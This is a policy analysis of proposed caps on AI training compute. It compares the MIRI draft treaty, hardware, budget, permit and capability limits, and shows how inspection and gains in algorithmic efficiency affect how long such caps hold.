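The draft defines its 10²³ limit in terms of a post-training run, but its articles on definitions and training do not say how to add up several such runs on one model. A series of runs could therefore exceed the limit in total even if each run complied. As a safeguard, both countries must approve every run above 10²², and their inspectors could refuse to let the series continue.

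Scher and colleagues propose limiting the compute used to train models. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they want to stop dangerous models before they exist. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everybody who runs it, which requires much more intrusive inspection than controlling the few companies able to train it.

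The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could test for that safely, the draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build such an AI.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They set the ceiling slightly below the leading models of August 2025 to leave a margin for better training methods, and the draft agreement restricts research on such methods for the same reason. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, losing the American lead and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that governments are not yet willing to sign it. The case for accepting those drawbacks depends on their view that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that a shorter or narrower halt might not prevent it. Someone mainly worried about cyberattacks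 has much less reason to accept a ceiling this low.

### Limits on speed and stock

A limit on hardware restricts total training, because total compute is speed multiplied by time. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. In that time the owner could complete one run of that size or about a hundred runs of 10²² FLOP, but not both.

A law could limit the speed of every training cluster. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the strict speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, a cluster running constantly would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year and take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, it would take about 116 days. A speed limit can therefore make a very large run impractically slow even if no rule forbids it, but it does not limit the number of clusters or their total computation over ten years.

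Aguirre applies his speed limit to inference (running a finished model). This restricts how much work a system can do in a day, which is the part of AI's power that accumulates.

A limit on the total stock of chips covers all clusters combined, which a limit on each cluster does not. In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, the United States and China cap their production of computing hardware and robots. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), governments would auction permits to build either, companies could trade the permits freely, and the state would pay out the revenue to its citizens. Companies would have to buy permits before building, which makes the system harder to evade than a tax on existing hardware.

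The drawback is that chips have many uses, so a hospital that wants to run an old, safe model would compete for the same hardware as a laboratory training a new one. However, arms control has limited the total number of weapons before, not just the size of each one. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each.

### One run of 10²⁶ or a hundred of 10²⁴

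A compute budget limits the total compute that one actor, or the whole world, may use for training runs. A company with a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP could train one model with all of it or a hundred models with 10²⁴ each. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the single large model would be about 17 months of progress ahead of the best of the hundred, so the same total can lead to very different levels of danger.

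The MIRI ceiling would instead forbid the single run and could allow all hundred smaller ones. A regulator who wants to limit both how capable the best model is and how many models there are needs both a ceiling and a budget.

Tradable training permits would need a ceiling on each run, whatever rules governed the trading. Trading carbon permits doesn't harm the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it. But if ten AI companies each had a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOP and one bought all the others' permits, the largest possible run would grow tenfold even though total compute stayed the same. Saving unused permits for later years, as many carbon markets allow, would create the same problem. A company that saved 10²⁵ FLOP a year for ten years could use it all on one run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

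A budget also needs a rule for which compute counts against it. If safety tests use up permits, a company has a reason to run fewer of them. If tests are exempt, an auditor has to check that a supposed test was not training. The EU's rules on synthetic data raise the same difficulty.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose the most detailed permit scheme for AI, with annual permits for the power that companies use to run models for customers. They left out training because they feared that capping all computation for AI development would be unrealistic and would damage research. They aim to lower emissions, make computing more efficient and give small companies and universities a better chance to compete.

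Each company would get its permits free, according to this formula:

permits = company's output × efficiency benchmark × adjustment factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. A company that uses half the benchmark power per FLOP would need only half its permits and could sell the rest.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that, in their model, a company uses less compute when permits have a price. If *a* is the running cost per FLOP, *b* is the permit price per FLOP and *k* describes how quickly extra compute improves performance, the company's best amount of compute falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). When *k* is 1 and the permit price is three times the running cost, the company uses half as much compute.

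This argument is more about price than about a fixed total. The number of free permits a company receives grows with its recent output and does not appear in the formula for the company's best choice. If all companies doubled their output, the regulator would hand out about twice as many permits, unless it tightened the benchmark. The scheme could still save energy, but a regulator could not use it unchanged to keep total compute below a chosen figure.

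A training budget would need a fixed total and a different way of sharing it out from one common method in carbon markets, which gives each company allowances for a fraction of its past emissions. For AI training, that method would reward the developers that had trained the largest models before the law took effect. An auction would avoid this but favour the richest developers, who are often the ones planning the largest runs.

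Of the proposals in the table of numbers, the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues comes closest to a budget, because it mentions quotas on compute use as one rule a global regime could set. Aguirre describes hardware that could enforce such a quota. Each chip would perform a licensed amount of training and then stop until it received new permission. If one authority licensed every chip, its records would also show the total amount of training licensed.

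### A ceiling on capability

A capability cap forbids any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities. It directly limits the highest capability that successive models can reach, but the risks from models below the cap can still add up.

Some treaty drafts already include a capability cap alongside their compute limits. Miotti's treaty would ban human-level AI outright, defining it as AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. The definition does not specify the tasks or the required score, so a company and an inspector could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model was legal.

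Precise tests can also be disputed. GPT-5 solved 29 per cent of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems in one run and 46 per cent over 32 runs, so a legal limit of 40 per cent would permit or forbid the same model depending on how many runs the rule allowed. Scores also depend on the prompts, as Scholefield and colleagues note. Hurried testers can miss abilities, as Anthropic's did in 2024, and under a cap the developer would have a strong financial reason not to look for abilities its testers had missed.

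Giving the job to a government institute removes that conflict of interest, but the tests still have technical limits. AISI has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones, which is the main reason they prefer to use compute as the trigger for a pause.

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti thinks that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is easier than helping a novice make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with novices. A trial would give much stronger evidence than a quiz, but it takes time, and the model already exists while the trial is running.

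Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply positive evidence that a model is safe, so uncertain results would count against the model instead of in its favour. This is a sensible correction for tests that tend to underestimate capabilities, though with today's methods it might block nearly every advanced model.

The hardest case is a model found to exceed the limit after it has been trained. In the invented series of five releases, the limit was 60 per cent and the fifth model scored 52. If the sixth scored 68, its developer would own an illegal model that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator could order the company to delete the model, store it securely or train it to refuse dangerous requests, but training it to refuse would not remove the ability from stolen weights. Aguirre warns of the enormous pressure there would be to use such a model and the constant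 temptation to leak or steal it.

Tests during training reduce this danger, because the developer can stop when a checkpoint comes close to the limit. The MIRI draft allows for such tests in its middle band. Scholefield and colleagues similarly recommend a treaty under which an international network of government institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

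### Slowing the pace

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment.

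Evaluators inside a company provide information but do not limit capability. The second step could become a cap, but it would need an agreed measure of how fast capability is growing. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The industry could, for example, agree to halve that to 7 points a year, measured from the best score on 1 January. One release that gained 7 points would count the same as seven releases that gained 1 point each, so a company could not avoid the limit by dividing an upgrade into small steps.

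The limit would delay progress without stopping it. That delay may be valuable if people use it to repair software, improve tests or write laws, but it would help little if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability and nobody is better prepared when models reach it.

Companies would also have to decide who may use the year's 7 points. If the first release of the year used them all, every competitor would have to hold back better models until January, so each company would rush to release first. Separate limits for each company would prevent this rush but let companies that are behind catch up faster than the leader could advance. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for industry-wide capability thresholds avoids the need to divide a shared allowance, but it slows development only if the required safeguards take longer to build than the models.

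The main objection to slowing down is that rivals may not do the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the fear that a government restraining its own industry will lose its technological lead to a foreign programme. Scher and colleagues accept that if America paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Amodei's proposal asks companies and governments to slow down together, which is consistent with Anthropic's earlier case against pausing alone. The White House has objected to restraint more generally. Bornstein and Bedi quote its 2025 position that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if America is to keep its lead.

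Plan A proposes a verified agreement to address the fear of foreign rivals. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, both countries would declare their computing hardware, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

*Agreements Have a Clock* identifies a weakness in such a pause. If both countries keep building chips, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier in less and less time, even if neither country openly breaks the agreement. For example, a hidden cluster running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. If hidden computing power doubled every year along with the legal stock, a cluster built five years later could do it in about one year. A long pause on training therefore also needs a limit on hardware, or inspections that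 improve as fast as the stock of chips grows.

### What an inspector has to find

Every compute cap depends on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspector's work into checking the facilities that countries have declared, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are manageable because an inspector can cut the power to a declared facility as a last resort, and because only a few companies make the essential parts of advanced AI chips.

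Hidden chips are a harder problem. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but has located the facilities for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can help detect large data centres. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one set of tests, an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A facility with 1,000 H100s uses the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

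Higher ceilings are easier to enforce. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, a hidden facility with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit that Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* propose. It could pass the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. A low ceiling gives a larger margin of safety against dangerous models, but inspectors have to find much smaller sites to enforce it. The MIRI draft therefore also relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers.

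A budget would require still more of the inspector, who would have to add up every run, including those too small to matter on their own. Missing a run of 10²² FLOP matters little under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a thousand missed runs of that size would use a tenth of a 10²⁶ FLOP budget.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government worked to disguise it. Their estimate for undisguised sites rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

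## Does a compute cap keep working as training methods improve?

Even if inspectors found every chip, a fixed compute cap would weaken each year, because developers keep learning to get more capability from the same number of operations. Most published estimates imply that, within about two years, a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that takes ten times as much compute to train today. A low cap could still delay dangerous models by years. Governments could lengthen the delay by lowering the cap over time, but each cut would make the cap harder to enforce.

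### How fast a fixed cap erodes

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the effective compute that a cap allows after t years is

effective cap = physical cap × gᵗ

and a tenfold rise takes log 10 / log g years. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty from MIRI, the formula gives these values:

| Efficiency growth per year | Effective cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to a tenfold rise |
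|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6x | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 years |
| 16x | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 0.8 years |
| 60x | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 0.6 years |

Better training methods can weaken a cap before it takes effect. Scher and colleagues warn that models trained at their proposed ceiling will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time governments sign an agreement. If negotiations took two years and efficiency grew 6x a year, the cap would start with an effective value of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

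### Where the growth rates come from

The 3x figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much compute a developer needed each year to train a model that predicted text equally well. That amount halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from better fine-tuning and prompting.

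The 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, also led by Ho, gives an estimate of 6x. Ho and colleagues found that b, the term for the training method in their scaling formula, rose by 0.297 units a year among the best models. With k at 0.168, e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The estimate ranges from 1x to 50x, mostly because k is so uncertain. The paper also estimates that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute, compared with 0.55 units for the best models, which did use more compute. A cap that froze compute would therefore let capability keep rising at a little over half its recent pace.

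The two highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For several scores on a common index, it tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each score between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16x a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented scores was about 60x. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the method gives erratic results, including a rate of 30,000x a year for one score level. The essay forecasts 20x for the following year, with a range of 2x to 200x.

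In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic attributed the result to a few models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, such as Grok 3. The author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B and still got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew the objection. Two other objections remained. Developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. Even so, the critic agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress.

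MIRI measured catch-up, or how quickly developers can repeat what others have already achieved. These developers can train on the leader's outputs and know the goal is reachable, so the 60x rate probably does not describe progress beyond the best existing models. With Ho and colleagues' central value of k, a 60x gain in efficiency would by itself add 0.69 units a year, more than the best models gained from better methods and more compute together.

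Under a worldwide cap, developers would probably catch up quickly with the best models from before the cap, then progress more slowly because they would have no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly four times the MIRI ceiling. If training efficiency improved 20x a year, a developer could match that model within the ceiling after about five months. At 3x a year, it would take about 15 months.

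The newest experiment gives a much lower rate of efficiency growth, 1.57x a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about five years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the whole period, better data brought a 12x gain and better model designs brought 3.7x. The experiment leaves out synthetic data, reinforcement learning and any gain that appears only in large runs, so 1.57x is probably too low for a leading company.

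Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and puts the figure at about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x. It describes the evidence as poor. For instance, some statistical estimates assume that every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false.

Agreement between estimates of algorithmic progress is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of between 3x and 4x a year, but one tracks the compute needed for training and another tracks the price of running open models, and there is no reason these should fall at the same speed. A government planning a cap would be wise to assume progress of something like 3x to 10x a year for new abilities and faster progress for old ones, and to allow for these rates being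 wrong.

### Would a cap slow the research too?

Researchers need compute to find better training methods, so a compute cap might also slow the improvements that would weaken it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimating the resources behind each from the paper that introduced it. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty.

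He considered two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the operations a researcher may use in a period, for example 10²¹ a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of a researcher's chips. The difference matters because nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP. Some of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, which a researcher can check without training a whole model, but they may need many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

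About half of the innovations Barnett studied would still have been possible if total FLOP had been capped at GPT-2's training compute, or if hardware had been capped at eight H100s. The MIRI draft allows 16 H100s outside monitored sites, twice that hardware cap. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The study counts only published experiments. It omits failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so real research used more compute than the catalogue shows. But researchers under a cap would have good reason to run smaller experiments and stop weak ones early, which could reduce the compute they need. The study also counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 5 per cent of the compute or 95 per cent.

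The past may also be a poor guide, because the compute used to develop a new innovation has grown by about 2.5x a year. If that growth continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might slow research considerably.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. It compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When the researchers added other innovations and extended the trend to the compute of leading models in 2023, the total gain was about 3,360x, compared with less than 100x in small runs.

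When a method saves more compute in larger runs, efficiency can improve through growth in compute alone. Suppose a method saves a factor of 10 in a run of 10²² FLOP and a factor of 100 in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that moves from the smaller run to the larger one appears to have become ten times more efficient, without any new invention. A company capped at 10²² FLOP stays at a factor of 10. Historical rates of efficiency growth, measured while compute was rising quickly, may therefore overstate how fast a fixed cap would erode. Gundlach and colleagues add that a cap could keep researchers from noticing some methods at all, because the benefits look small in small runs.

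Barnett estimates that researchers developed the Transformer with about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A strict compute cap would not have prevented its invention, but it would have kept much of its benefit out of reach.

How much this helps a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is uncertain. The 2023 runs that Gundlach and colleagues considered used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a developer under the MIRI cap could still get every gain they describe. They also extrapolated from tiny experiments, by about five orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does. If a cap halved the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, from 6x to about 2.4x a year, a tenfold rise would take 2.6 years instead of 1.3.

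A compute cap could weaken faster if AI systems took over the work of AI researchers, because they might find better training methods much more quickly even with the same compute. The Epoch AI article predicts that the need for compute will restrain this, but still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in training efficiency in one year. A training run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one that would have needed 10²⁹ FLOP with the previous year's methods.

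### Old abilities spread while new ones appear

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model. The richest developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they usually reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

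A cap on each run restrains the second effect by stopping the leaders from adding compute to their better methods, so new abilities arrive more slowly. It does not restrain the first, because it does not affect small developers whose runs were always below the limit. If an ability needs 10²⁴ FLOP today and efficiency grows 6x a year, in about two and a half years it will need only 10²² FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no permission. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used for earlier estimates, the cost would fall from about $1.4 million to $14,000, even if chips became no cheaper.

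A low cap also shrinks the leaders' advantage. Without one, a few large companies would probably discover a dangerous ability first, and Pilz and colleagues suggest they could use their lead to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. When thousands of organisations can afford a run at the cap, many might reach the same ability at about the same time. The MIRI draft's permits reduce this problem, but a cap alone would not. One benefit of slowing the leaders is that smaller developers would have fewer strong models to copy or distil.

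### Gains after the large run

A developer can also improve a model without another large training run. Post-training has probably brought the largest recent gains. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from post-training alone. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. By their formula, a developer using unchanged methods would need about 190 times the training compute for the same gain (80 to 1,500 times across the range of k).

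A cap on cumulative training compute would include OpenAI's reinforcement learning. A cap on pre-training alone would not cover any of the gain from it. Outsiders do not know how much compute OpenAI used for those stages, so they cannot say which of the models would have stayed below a cumulative limit.

Using more compute when a model runs also helps, as GPT-5's repeated runs on FrontierMath showed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which gain from both extra training and longer answers, did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. Scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time the length of the reasoning is multiplied by a given factor, so each further gain takes more compute than the last. A limit on chips would restrain this use of compute, but a limit on training would not.

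The benefit of tools is harder to express in terms of training compute. Connecting a finished model to a web browser or a program that runs code adds nothing to the model's training total. According to a 2023 estimate listed by Epoch AI, individual improvements made after pre-training, including prompting and search methods, are usually equivalent to a 5x to 30x increase in training compute. That estimate is old, and a tool's value depends heavily on the task.

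Distillation can take even less compute. DistilBERT, which predates the current generation of chatbots, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the model it learned from, with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Under a cap, distillation would quickly bring new models up to the level of old ones, but it would do much less to take them further. Epoch AI notes that it reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without giving access to a higher one.

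### Lowering the cap on a schedule

To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by g every year. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would soon be very low:

| Efficiency growth per year | Cut needed each year | Cap after 3 years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 67% | 3.7 × 10²² | 26 days |
| 6x | 83% | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 16x | 94% | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 4 hours |
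| 60x | 98% | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |

If training efficiency improves 6x a year, inspectors would have to find illegal runs that finish in three days on only 16 chips. The rule would also begin to cover ordinary university research. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call algorithmic progress one of the core difficulties for inspectors. They add that developers may learn to spread one run over many sites, so inspectors would need to watch even fairly small data centres.

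A schedule for lowering the cap also depends on an accurate forecast of efficiency gains. If the cap falls by 3x a year while efficiency grows by 6x, the effective cap still doubles every year. If the cap falls by 6x while efficiency grows by only 3x, the effective cap halves every year and blocks work that is no more dangerous than before. No schedule would affect the models that people already have.

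### Limits on research

The MIRI draft tries to slow improvements in training methods by banning research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine inspections. If the ban worked, a fixed cap would stay effective without having to be lowered to the level of a few chips. Barnett likewise suggests that governments combine compute caps with legal controls, because caps alone would still allow too much research.

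The ban would restrict science and be hard to enforce, since a team that needed only eight chips could easily work in secret. It might also have to be broad. If Patel and Han are right that better data matters more than better designs, at least in small runs, a government would have to decide whether to prohibit new ways of filtering web pages, which also have harmless uses. Methods already published would also remain available.

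### Recalibration by testing

A third approach is to measure how much the cap has weakened instead of predicting it. For example, a government institute could test the best models trained under the cap every six months and lower the cap if the models had improved too much. The MIRI draft would allow this, because its members could change the thresholds after it takes effect.

Under Ho and colleagues' formula, if the best capped model gained 0.3 units, regulators would have to divide the cap by e^(0.3/k) to bring new models back to the old level. The divisor is about 6 with the central estimate of k, but it ranges from 4.5 to 12 across the three model families. Even if regulators measured the gain perfectly, they would still be unsure how far to lower the cap.

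Recalibration can adjust for unexpected developments that a schedule would miss, including better training methods. It requires a permanent testing programme, with experts who try to get the most out of each model through fine-tuning, tools and long reasoning. Like a capability cap, it also responds late, and a developer that keeps its best method secret may delay the discovery further.

### How much time a leaking cap buys

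Defenders of a cap can reply that it does not have to last forever. Suppose that today's largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, that the compute of the largest runs grows 4x a year without a cap (close to the 4.1x that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models), and that danger begins at an effective compute of 10²⁸ FLOP. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, developers without a cap reach the danger level after log 100 / log(4g) years. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, they have to cover a factor of 10,000 through efficiency alone, which takes log 10,000 / log g years.

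| Efficiency growth per year | Danger level without a cap | Danger level with the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.9 years | 8.4 years | 6.5 years |
| 6x | 1.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 16x | 1.1 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 60x | 0.8 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |

Developers could shorten the delay by using existing models to catch up. If they covered the first factor of 100 at 20x a year and then advanced at 6x a year, they would reach the danger level after 4.1 years instead of 5.1, and the cap would delay them by 2.7 years. Slower research would lengthen the delay. The example also assumes that nobody cheats and that further training of existing models, which start at 10²⁶ FLOP, is controlled. Without a separate limit like the one in the MIRI draft, developers could continue training those models.

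Most of the delay comes from setting the cap far below today's largest runs. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the level that Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* propose, the delay in this example would be about three months at 3x a year. At the three faster rates there would be no delay, because developers would reach the danger level before any run exceeded the cap.
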